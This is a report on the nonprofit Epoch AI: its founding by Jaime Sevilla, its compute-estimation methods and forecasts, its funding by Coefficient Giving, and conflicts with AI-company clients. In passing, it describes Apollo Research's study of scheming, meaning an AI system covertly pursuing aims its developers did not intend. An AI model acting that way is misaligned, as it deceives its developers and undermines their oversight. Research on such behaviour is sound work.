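# Epoch AI under Jaime Sevilla: its forecasting research, its funders and the FrontierMath dispute

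## How Epoch AI began and what Sevilla runs

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on artificial intelligence to measure how fast it is advancing and forecast where it is going. Jaime Sevilla, a Spanish researcher who trained in mathematics and computer engineering, founded it with six colleagues in 2022 and now runs it as chief executive. Governments, journalists, investors and AI companies use its figures. Few of them could reproduce an Epoch estimate, so they have to trust the researchers who made it, and it matters to them who pays those researchers. Most of the money has come from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists companies whose products Epoch tests, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

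Policymakers came to depend on Epoch's data early. Henshall (2024) reported in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, a profile for *Time*, that the Dutch government's paper on generative AI and a British-commissioned review of AI safety both cite Epoch. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set stricter rules for models above a certain amount of computing power, and Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, told Henshall that no other database on the subject was as exhaustive. Heim has a stake in Epoch's reputation, but outsiders describe a similar reliance. Luke Muehlhauser leads AI governance and policy work at Coefficient Giving, Epoch's largest funder. He wrote in Epoch AI's (2026) impact report for 2025 that Epoch's reports often supply numbers for the funder's own analysis of when advanced AI will arrive, which guides its AI grants. Because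 Epoch chose which testimonials to print, they are weak evidence of how satisfied users are in general, though good evidence that such users exist.

Much of Epoch's work concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. A thousand chips each running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would perform roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP in a hundred days. Epoch also builds and runs benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Its best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned.

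Epoch spent its first years under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money and employs staff on behalf of a project without its own legal entity. Discussions of Epoch's finances also mention general support grants, which the recipient may spend on any of its work, whereas a project grant pays for one job.

### From volunteers to an organisation

Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and earned his degrees at the Complutense University. In his first year there, he gave a talk on rationality and artificial intelligence at his old high school. Pablo Villalobos, a student in the audience, later became his first collaborator. Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, and pandemic restrictions left him time to think about where the field was heading. He told Henshall he was surprised to find that nobody was systematically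 analysing the trends in machine learning.

He and Villalobos started to do it in their spare time, going through hundreds of academic papers and noting how much computing power and data had gone into each significant model. The job was too large for two people, so Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI's current account of itself, dates this volunteer group to 2021 and describes its members as wanting more rigour in a field full of "hype and vibes". Early in 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a paper on the training compute of more than a hundred models, and released the dataset with it. *The Economist* and Our World in Data both used the paper.

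Sevilla then asked philanthropic donors for money. At a retreat in April 2022, the members decided to form an organisation, and they chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI's launch announcement named seven founders: Sevilla as director, Tamay Besiroglu as associate director, Heim, Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán (known as Edu Roldán), Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Epoch AI planned to hire two to four people that summer, at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000.

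Three of the seven, Sevilla, Ho and Roldán, have stayed. The 2026 staff list in Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* gives Ho's role as researcher and Roldán's as software engineer, and Epoch AI was still publishing work by Ho in July 2026. Villalobos has moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. His GovAI profile, *Pablo Villalobos*, lists him as a scholar of threat modelling, the study of how AI might cause harm. Heim held a post at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*. He now works independently on semiconductors and AI policy.

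The other two left to start very different organisations. Hobbhahn created Apollo Research, which studies scheming, the possibility that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Besiroglu left in 2025 to create Mechanize, a start-up that makes data for automating people's jobs. Sevilla discussed both departures in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay he signed as director. He called it natural for staff to "grow in directions beyond our organization" and denied that Epoch was meant as an incubator for companies.

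### Sevilla's job and the people around him

Sevilla was interested in forecasting before Epoch AI existed. He led investigations into forecast aggregation, according to *Jaime Sevilla* from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, where he is a research affiliate. Forecast aggregation is the problem of how best to combine the probabilities that several forecasters give for the same event into a single number. He also helped found Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works on the management of global risks in Spanish-speaking countries, according to Catalyze Impact's event notice *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI*. He cites the economist William Nordhaus as a model for Epoch. He told Henshall that he wanted to do for AI what Nordhaus did for climate change, which was to put the subject on a quantitative footing that others could build on.

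Sevilla's title has changed twice. He was director at the launch and still signed as director in June 2025. The staff list from earlier in 2026 gives his title as executive director, and his current profile, Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*, gives it as chief executive officer. The title of the second-in-command, María de la Lama, changed similarly, from head of operations on that staff list to chief operating officer in Epoch AI's *María de la Lama*. Epoch AI appears to be adopting the usual corporate titles as it grows, and there is no sign that Sevilla gained new powers.

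What he decides is easiest to see in hiring and in the choice of projects. Managers pick their own recruits, but the chief executive or the chief operating officer, or both, must approve each one. On projects, Sevilla's 2025 essay lists the questions that Epoch asks before it takes on a partner:

- whether the work will deepen its understanding of AI
- whether the partner makes decisions that affect the course of AI, with governments preferred
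- whether Epoch can publish the results
- whether it can learn from the partner
- whether the price is at least what an industry consultant would charge

The list now in Epoch AI's *Funders* includes an item that was missing a year earlier, whether Epoch will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This is arguably the most important item for an organisation that sells research to the companies it measures. The essay had already committed Epoch to reporting what the data show, whatever the narrative.

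Sevilla still does research. In 2026 he was an author of articles on whether AI companies can become profitable and on whether demand for computing capacity is growing faster than supply.

Sevilla answers to a board of four directors: himself, de la Lama, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra. Two of the four are therefore the executives whose work a board would ordinarily supervise. The other two come from AI forecasting. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy when he advised Epoch at its launch. Cotra devised the "biological anchors" model, a well-known attempt to predict when transformative AI will arrive, which Ho analysed in detail in one of Epoch's first publications. Both know the subject well enough to question the research, but it is less clear that such a small board, so close to the field, would be as sceptical about a conflict of interest as an outsider would.

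Under Sevilla, Yafah Edelman heads the work on data and trends. Jean-Stanislas Denain leads the Insights team, according to his Epoch AI profile. The other senior researchers on the 2026 staff list were David Owen, Greg Burnham and Ben Cottier. Epoch's outside advisers include Neil Thompson, who researches the economics of computing and has advised Epoch since its launch, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

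### Growth and legal independence

At the time of its *2022 impact report*, Epoch AI had 13 staff, many of them part-time, equivalent to nine full-time employees. Epoch was not a separate legal entity. Rethink Priorities, a research charity with an AI governance team, was its fiscal sponsor and handled much of its operational work. Epoch credited the charity's Special Projects team with a core part in its success.

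The headcount hardly changed for two years. Henshall counted 13 employees around the world in June 2024. In early 2025 Epoch left its sponsor to become an independent 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, and gained a board as a result. Four people left for Mechanize that year, but Epoch still reported 21 full-time staff in January 2026.

Then it began to grow much faster. In a mid-2026 job advertisement, *Head of People*, Epoch AI put its size at around 30 and said it planned to reach around 70 within six to eight months. It wanted someone who would notice early when hiring fell behind that plan. The post offered between $145,000 and $193,000 to a candidate outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which suggests how much Epoch had changed since 2022, even allowing for the post's seniority. Epoch now has its headquarters in San Francisco, an office across the bay in Berkeley, and staff in several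 countries.

### From supporting AI strategy to informing everyone

The founders described Epoch's purpose in 2022 in terms that fairly few readers would have recognised. According to the launch announcement, Epoch "works to support AI strategy" and to improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It wanted to find out when and how such systems would arrive because it thought this would help "grantmakers, policy-makers, and technical researchers" decide what to do. In support, a footnote cited an essay by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, on why the speed of AI's takeoff matters for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In its impact report for the same year, Epoch also hoped to enable "better governance" during the economic transition that advanced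 AI might bring.

By 2026 Epoch AI's intended audience had become society as a whole. Epoch AI says in *Making sense of AI* that its goal is to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", on a scientific foundation "neutral to any specific agenda", and in *For press* it calls itself a "nonadvocacy research nonprofit". Its subject matter has widened too. It still covers transformative AI, but the newsletter by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on the flow of AI chips into each country and on how often biologists acknowledge using language models, topics that interest people who have never thought about transformative AI.

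Epoch now presents neutrality as the reason it was founded, but its launch announcement does not contain the word. The announcement does not advocate any policy either, and Epoch could fairly say that it was impartial in practice from the start, since it gathered data because it distrusted hype. But in 2022 the data was meant both to inform the public and to help a particular set of people steer a technology they expected to be momentous. The explicit promise to serve all sides equally came later, and Sevilla had made it by June 2025, when he wrote that Epoch was "not an AI policy think tank".

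As part of this promise, Epoch does not lobby or make policy recommendations, though American law allows a charity of its kind a limited amount of lobbying. Staff may voice their own opinions, and in 2024 their personal forecasts for when transformative AI would arrive ranged from a decade to a century away. Epoch does brief politicians, and in 2025 it spoke to members of the US Congress and to the British government's AI directorate.

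It is sometimes hard to tell a briefing from a recommendation. Epoch's own example is a law that regulates AI developers above some threshold of training compute. Epoch might estimate how many developers the law would cover, and add that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold over time. For a legislator who wants a narrow law, this amounts to advice on how to write one. The distinction still holds because the legislator chose the goal and Epoch only did the calculation, though someone had to decide that this was the calculation worth doing.

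Epoch also takes no side on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, a question on which its staff disagree. It accepts projects that may speed up AI development, such as FrontierMath, and projects that may slow it down, provided that their main purpose is public understanding. Epoch's own management judges whether each project meets that condition.

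## How Epoch measures and forecasts AI progress

Epoch makes most of its forecasts the same way. Its researchers choose the AI models that mattered, estimate how much computation each took to train, and fit an exponential curve to the results. Then they look for anything that could stop the growth, such as a shortage of electricity, and extend the curve as far as those limits allow. The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand, but it is difficult to decide which models to include and how to handle numbers that AI companies keep secret.

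### Estimating the compute of one model

Epoch keeps its estimates in a public database, which covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. When a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch enters that figure. Otherwise its researchers use one of two methods, which they explain in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. They prefer to count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

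A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, Epoch counts only those.

The other method starts from the hardware:

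training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the developer gets in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and large training runs typically reach 30–50%.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model it released in 2024, for both methods to work. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the second, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) reports that the training used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days, which is 27.6 million chip-hours, or about 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the cluster could have performed at most 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it performed 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

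The gap of about 5% comes from the guess of 40%, since the two estimates match at 38%. Any guess from 30% to 50% would have been reasonable, and across that range the hardware method gives estimates from 3 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it can.

### What Epoch guesses, and how far off it may be

Epoch has to fill gaps in the published information for many models. OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100, but gave neither the utilisation nor the number format, which affects a chip's speed. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and the 16-bit format that a large company would probably have used that year, and estimated the training compute at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. In harder cases, its researchers infer the type of chip from the developer and the date, or the length of training from press reports.

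When Epoch knows almost nothing about the hardware or data used to train a model, it estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute the model probably needed to reach its scores. Epoch labels these estimates for exclusion from studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, since using them there would be circular.

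Each database entry has a confidence grade that corresponds to a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as speculative because it relies on second-hand reporting. The interval therefore runs from roughly 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An interval that wide is awkward for a regulator, because the threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4's interval extends far above and below it. Epoch can still give officials a rough count. By June 2025 it had identified over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI. Officials use Epoch's work. The Dutch government cited it in its paper on generative AI, and Epoch lists Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among its partners,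 along with Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field.

### From single models to a trend

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of estimate to 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. They plotted the logarithm of training compute against publication date and fitted straight lines, since steady exponential growth looks straight on such a plot. The slope of a line gives the doubling time. Compute that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, so a doubling time of six months means fourfold growth per year.

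| Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time in months (range) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5× |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3× |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3× |

Early growth in training compute roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Growth sped up around 2010 with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Starting in late 2015 with DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo, large companies trained a separate group of models that used about a hundred times more compute than the rest.

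The third line is the weakest, because Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by intuition and found a statistical criterion for the choice afterwards. They also warned that the apparently slower growth in this group could be noise. In a six-year forecast, the regular-scale line implies growth of about 6,300 times and the large-scale line about 150 times. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had drawn a single line through 15 systems and found a doubling time of 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold growth a year. Sevilla's group thought this analysis had too few models to tell the two trends apart.

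By 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about 4 times a year. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch's more recent figure as 4.4 times a year since 2010, a doubling time of 5.6 months, which is almost exactly the 2022 result for regular-scale models. The trend spans so many orders of magnitude that individual estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten without much effect on it, as long as the errors are random. But if developers' growing secrecy led Epoch to overestimate the compute used for recent models in particular, its estimated growth rate would be too high.

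### Could the growth last until 2030?

Llama 3.1 was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year for six years from that level, a training run in 2030 would use roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In its 2024 report, Epoch asked whether any physical constraint would prevent a run of that size, and estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
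|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | n/a | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the unavoidable delay each time a model processes a batch of data and updates itself, and it limits how many updates fit in a run of fixed length. Developers can put more data into each batch, but beyond some size this helps less and less. Epoch expected power to be the first limit on growth. Llama 3.1's cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run 5,000 times larger would need less than 5,000 times the power, because Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, a simpler number format to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these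 would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama 3.1's, or some 6 gigawatts. Epoch concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, but did not predict that companies would pay for them.

Two years later, construction is keeping pace with the forecast. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site then held the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, and Meta plans to have 3.7 million at one site in January 2028. The 2030 training run would need almost 20 million, which a single site would reach during 2029 if the doubling continued. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* draws on satellite images and building permits, so this is a real test of the forecast. However, Epoch is evaluating its own forecast, and its data cover only an estimated 44% of the world's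 AI compute.

Chip supply is less reassuring. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training runs grow fourfold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips rises by 60% a year, or more than sixfold in four years. This is possible at first because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. But Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that scaling could not continue indefinitely without a faster buildout, which would require "dramatic economic changes" when capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

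Companies also don't always carry out the largest training run they can. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI noted in 2025, because it focused on further training a smaller model. So the 2024 forecast looks sound as an estimate of how large a training run data centres will be able to support, but much less certain as a prediction of how large a run any company will carry out.

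### Running out of text

Epoch's record on training data is worse. In November 2022, Villalobos and his co-authors estimated that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 revision, Epoch put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and the date of exhaustion between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki.

Epoch's scaling report of the same year estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers get the best results by enlarging the model along with the data, so training on 30 times more text would mean 30 times more parameters and 900 times more compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that would take about five years, which put the "data wall" around 2029, years later than the first warning had predicted.

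Text may also matter less than it did. Epoch AI thought that images, video and audio could triple the available data, and that text written by AI models might add much more. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) concluded that data could keep pace with the other trends until the end of the decade. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from outside Epoch AI, is more pessimistic and forecasts that natural text will run out at about the time that compute growth falls to a third or a quarter of its present rate. The window in the 2024 forecast has only just opened, so it is too early to tell which view is right.

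### A single scale for capability

Compute is only an input, so Epoch needs a separate measure of what models can do. Individual benchmarks are poor measures over long periods because good models soon score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch then finds the values that best fit all the known results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

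Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Epoch found a rise of 6 points a year for models without this feature. It has also switched to Bayesian statistics, which directly estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of two close scores can easily be wrong. Epoch owns the index, but Google DeepMind, whose models appear in it, supported the research that led to the method, according to Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements*.

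### Sevilla's estimates of supply and profit

Sevilla's 2026 articles apply the same approach to economics. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), he and Luke Emberson asked how many tokens the world's chips could produce for users. They modeled 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of global capacity, running one open model, Kimi K2.6. They calculated the time needed for computation and for moving data in and out of memory, then adjusted these figures using 111 real test runs. They estimated that the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the very long requests that AI agents make.

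Demand was harder to estimate than supply. Epoch looked at Google's published token counts, and at how many tokens would be needed if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Apple and Meta. The estimates ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, against 3.4-fold for supply. Epoch concluded that a shortage was probably near and that large models would become more expensive to use, while ordinary users moved to smaller ones.

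Epoch AI acknowledged the weak point in its analysis, that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the demand figures are. Supply has since grown faster than the article projected, at least for agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to serve agents' requests had risen 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested a claim by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that each model earns back its own development costs. They estimated from press reports and visa filings that OpenAI took in $6 billion during GPT-5's four months as its main model and spent $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users, for a gross margin of about 30%. Salaries, marketing and administration used up the $2 billion gross profit. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion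 on research in the four months before launch, more than twice that profit.

By their calculations, GPT-5 did not pay for itself, though they still thought it "very possible" that AI companies would become profitable as revenue grew. They revised the article in March 2026 after people familiar with the matter gave them better figures, and they disclosed that Epoch has commercial relationships with both companies.

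### When advanced AI will arrive

Epoch has been more reluctant to put a date on transformative AI. One of its models gave even odds of it arriving by 2033, but Sevilla stressed to Henshall in 2024 that this was only one model. His own most specific forecast comes from a September 2025 podcast, in which he and Yafah Edelman looked ahead to 2040. Epoch summarises it as automated coding, economic growth of 10% and "wild uncertainty after 2035". The two disagreed about the mechanisms, so the summary is more a shared outline than Sevilla's own prediction.

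*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, uses Epoch's data but expects much faster change. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superhuman AI follows within months. It accepts roughly the same figures for chips and training compute as Epoch does, but differs on whether automated researchers could speed up progress dramatically without a matching increase in computing power. Millions of AI researchers would remove the main constraint if that constraint is a lack of better ideas, but if ideas need large experiments to test them, the supply of chips would limit progress however many researchers there were.

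*AI 2027* centres on AI speeding up its own development. Epoch's baseline extends the trends it can measure, but Epoch lists substantial automation of research among the developments that could break them. Evidence from autumn 2026 is mixed. In October, Elliot Stewart wrote in *The Epoch Brief* about InnovationEval, a new Epoch benchmark that tests whether leading models can automate AI research. Stewart's short answer was "not yet". A month later, Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models on the ECI. AI's help with its own development could explain that, though Epoch cautioned that it was a single data point.

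## Who pays for Epoch, and the dispute over its purpose

Epoch AI gives most of its research away, so donors and clients have to pay for it. One donor, Coefficient Giving, has supplied nearly all the donations. Epoch lists nine grants from it, including six made when it was called Open Philanthropy.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
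| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

The October 2026 grant makes up almost half of the total. Listed gifts from other funders with a stated amount add up to $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving's share is about 96%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in two grants in 2026, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000, and Likith Govindaiah gave $400,000. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for a pilot of a new benchmark. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems,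 but Epoch doesn't state the amount.

Epoch and Good Ventures, the foundation that paid for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommended, give different dates for the $4.13 million grant. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does. Epoch reported raising "over ten million dollars" in 2025. Its listed gifts for that year total $9.96 million without the disputed grant and $14.1 million with it, which slightly favours Epoch's date. The two organisations may have recorded different steps of the same grant.

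### What the 96% leaves out

Epoch does not list gifts below $70,000 or publish the amounts of its paid contracts. Tax filings show part of its contract income for 2024, when Epoch had set up its own corporation but still did most of its business through its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities. The new corporation earned $100,000 in fees for its work that year and received $80,010 in contributions, according to Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a summary of the corporation's first tax return.

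The sponsor's filing, Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), reports $1,909,530 from research contracts. It doesn't separate Epoch's contracts from those of the sponsor's own researchers and other projects. If the sponsor booked all of Epoch's contracts on that line, Epoch earned at most about $2 million from clients in 2024, roughly half the grant that Epoch dates to the same year. The figure was probably much lower, since Rethink Priorities sells research too. But most of the engagements Epoch now lists began in 2025 or 2026, so clients may matter more to its budget today.

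### How a funder could steer Epoch

A funder can influence a grantee without commenting on its findings. An organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder can hardly afford to lose it, and with short grants, the funder decides sooner whether to renew. Grants for specific projects determine what the staff work on. Staff may also avoid research the funder would dislike because they hope the grant will be renewed.

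Epoch AI has depended on one funder, Open Philanthropy, from the start. In early 2023 it was running largely on its first grant, of $1.96 million, and was trying to raise $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023. That April, Open Philanthropy gave it $6.92 million, 14% more than it was seeking from all donors. The grant may have been meant for a longer period or a larger staff than Epoch had planned, but Open Philanthropy's short public description doesn't include a breakdown. Either way, Epoch no longer needed a second large donor, and none has appeared in its list of gifts since.

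The length of the grants gives the funder some further power. Good Ventures describes the $4.13 million as support for two years, which is long enough to finish most research projects but short for an organisation that hires permanent staff. Epoch could face the same problem on a larger scale as it grows. If each of the roughly 70 people it plans to employ cost $200,000 a year, its payroll would be $14 million a year, and the October 2026 grant would cover it for a little over a year and a half.

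However, more than 92% of the money is general support, and the project grants come to only $3.6 million. Open Philanthropy gave the $188,558 for "worldview investigations", research on the large assumptions behind a view of AI, although Epoch lists the sum under general support. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, the $70,000 for FrontierMath was to pay for a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems, so that Epoch could compare their scores with those of AI models. It also covered checks that the benchmark captured everything the models could do. These grants clearly determined what Epoch did, but we can't tell from the public descriptions who had the idea.

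Open Philanthropy gave forecasting as its reason for funding Epoch. Its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* describes Epoch as an organisation that studies trends in machine learning and forecasts transformative AI. A year later, Open Philanthropy added the economic effects of advanced AI to that description. It made all of these grants under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and this later became important in the dispute over Epoch's purpose.

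The funder's documented influence on Epoch is modest. It earmarked about 8% of its money for particular work, it uses Epoch's numbers to plan its own AI grants, and one of Epoch's four directors, Tom Davidson, used to work there. It is reasonable to suspect that the funder also influences which questions Epoch studies, but that is an inference. Sevilla's group was already measuring training compute before the first grant, so the funder may simply have chosen researchers who shared its interests. There is no public sign that it ever changed a finding, but this is only weak reassurance because researchers who avoid a topic to protect a grant renewal leave no record.

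### Clients, safeguards and shares

Epoch's clients include most of the leading American AI companies. It lists these engagements and may leave out those worth less than $30,000:

| Client | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Development of FrontierMath (2024–25); audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for Open Problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); evaluation of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
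| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024–25) |
| Advanced Research + Invention Agency (UK) | Analysis of chip generations (2025) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations (2025–26) |
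| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on trends in reinforcement learning (2025) |
| AI Index | Report on the cost of AI development and a study of AI applications (2024–25) |
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) | Report on the energy demand of AI training (2024–25) |
| METR, an AI evaluator | Software engineering benchmark (2025) |

Some of this work is clearly useful to the public. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast how much electricity AI will need, which helps power companies plan their grids, and Epoch says the partnership has made its energy estimates more accurate. The evaluations are more delicate because Google DeepMind and xAI have paid Epoch to test models, while Epoch also publicly ranks the leading models against one another. Epoch has an interest in being hired again by companies that want good scores.

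Epoch's main safeguard is the list of questions it uses to choose partners, especially the one about editorial independence. It also promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Its pricing rule is meant to keep donors from subsidising companies, and it reinvests any profit in its work, mainly its public research. It sometimes accepts work it cannot publish, such as advice to governments on sensitive subjects.

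These are sensible rules, though Epoch enforces them itself. The disclosure promise is the easiest for an outsider to check, and it matters most because Epoch at first concealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. But Epoch does not promise to publish prices, so a reader can find out that OpenAI has hired it three times but not whether OpenAI provides 1% or 20% of its income.

Epoch also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares should gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most. If AI advances quickly, Epoch will probably have more money when governments and the public most need good information. This is a reasonable hedge for a charity, but it also gives Epoch a financial stake in an industry whose profits and growth it forecasts. Epoch does not publish the size of the holdings or name the companies,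 so outsiders cannot tell how large the conflict of interest is.

The investment firms among its clients make this more awkward. They buy Epoch's views on AI to inform their decisions, although its *General Disclaimer of Consulting Services* warns clients not to treat anything in a consultation as investment advice.

### The departures for Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company set out to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn whole jobs by trial and error, along with the tests and training data the agents would need. Its declared goal was the "full automation of the economy". The founders argued that existing models were too unreliable for long tasks, that such training would help, and that automating all labour would make people enormously richer. Epoch shared the announcement and wished them luck.

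Besiroglu co-founded Epoch. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2024), filed that December for Epoch's new corporation, names him as chief executive and Sevilla as treasurer. These titles may have been a formality, since Rethink Priorities' tax return for the same year lists Sevilla as Epoch's CEO and Besiroglu as its associate director.

Many of the critics were effective altruists, part of a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good and often treats AI as a grave danger. They complained that donors worried about AI had paid for the research and careers of people who now wanted to speed it up. Donors had supported these careers. Rethink Priorities, which gets most of its income from contributions, paid Besiroglu $207,277 in 2024. It also paid $139,182 for "expert research support" to a contractor it lists as Ege Eredil, evidently Erdil.

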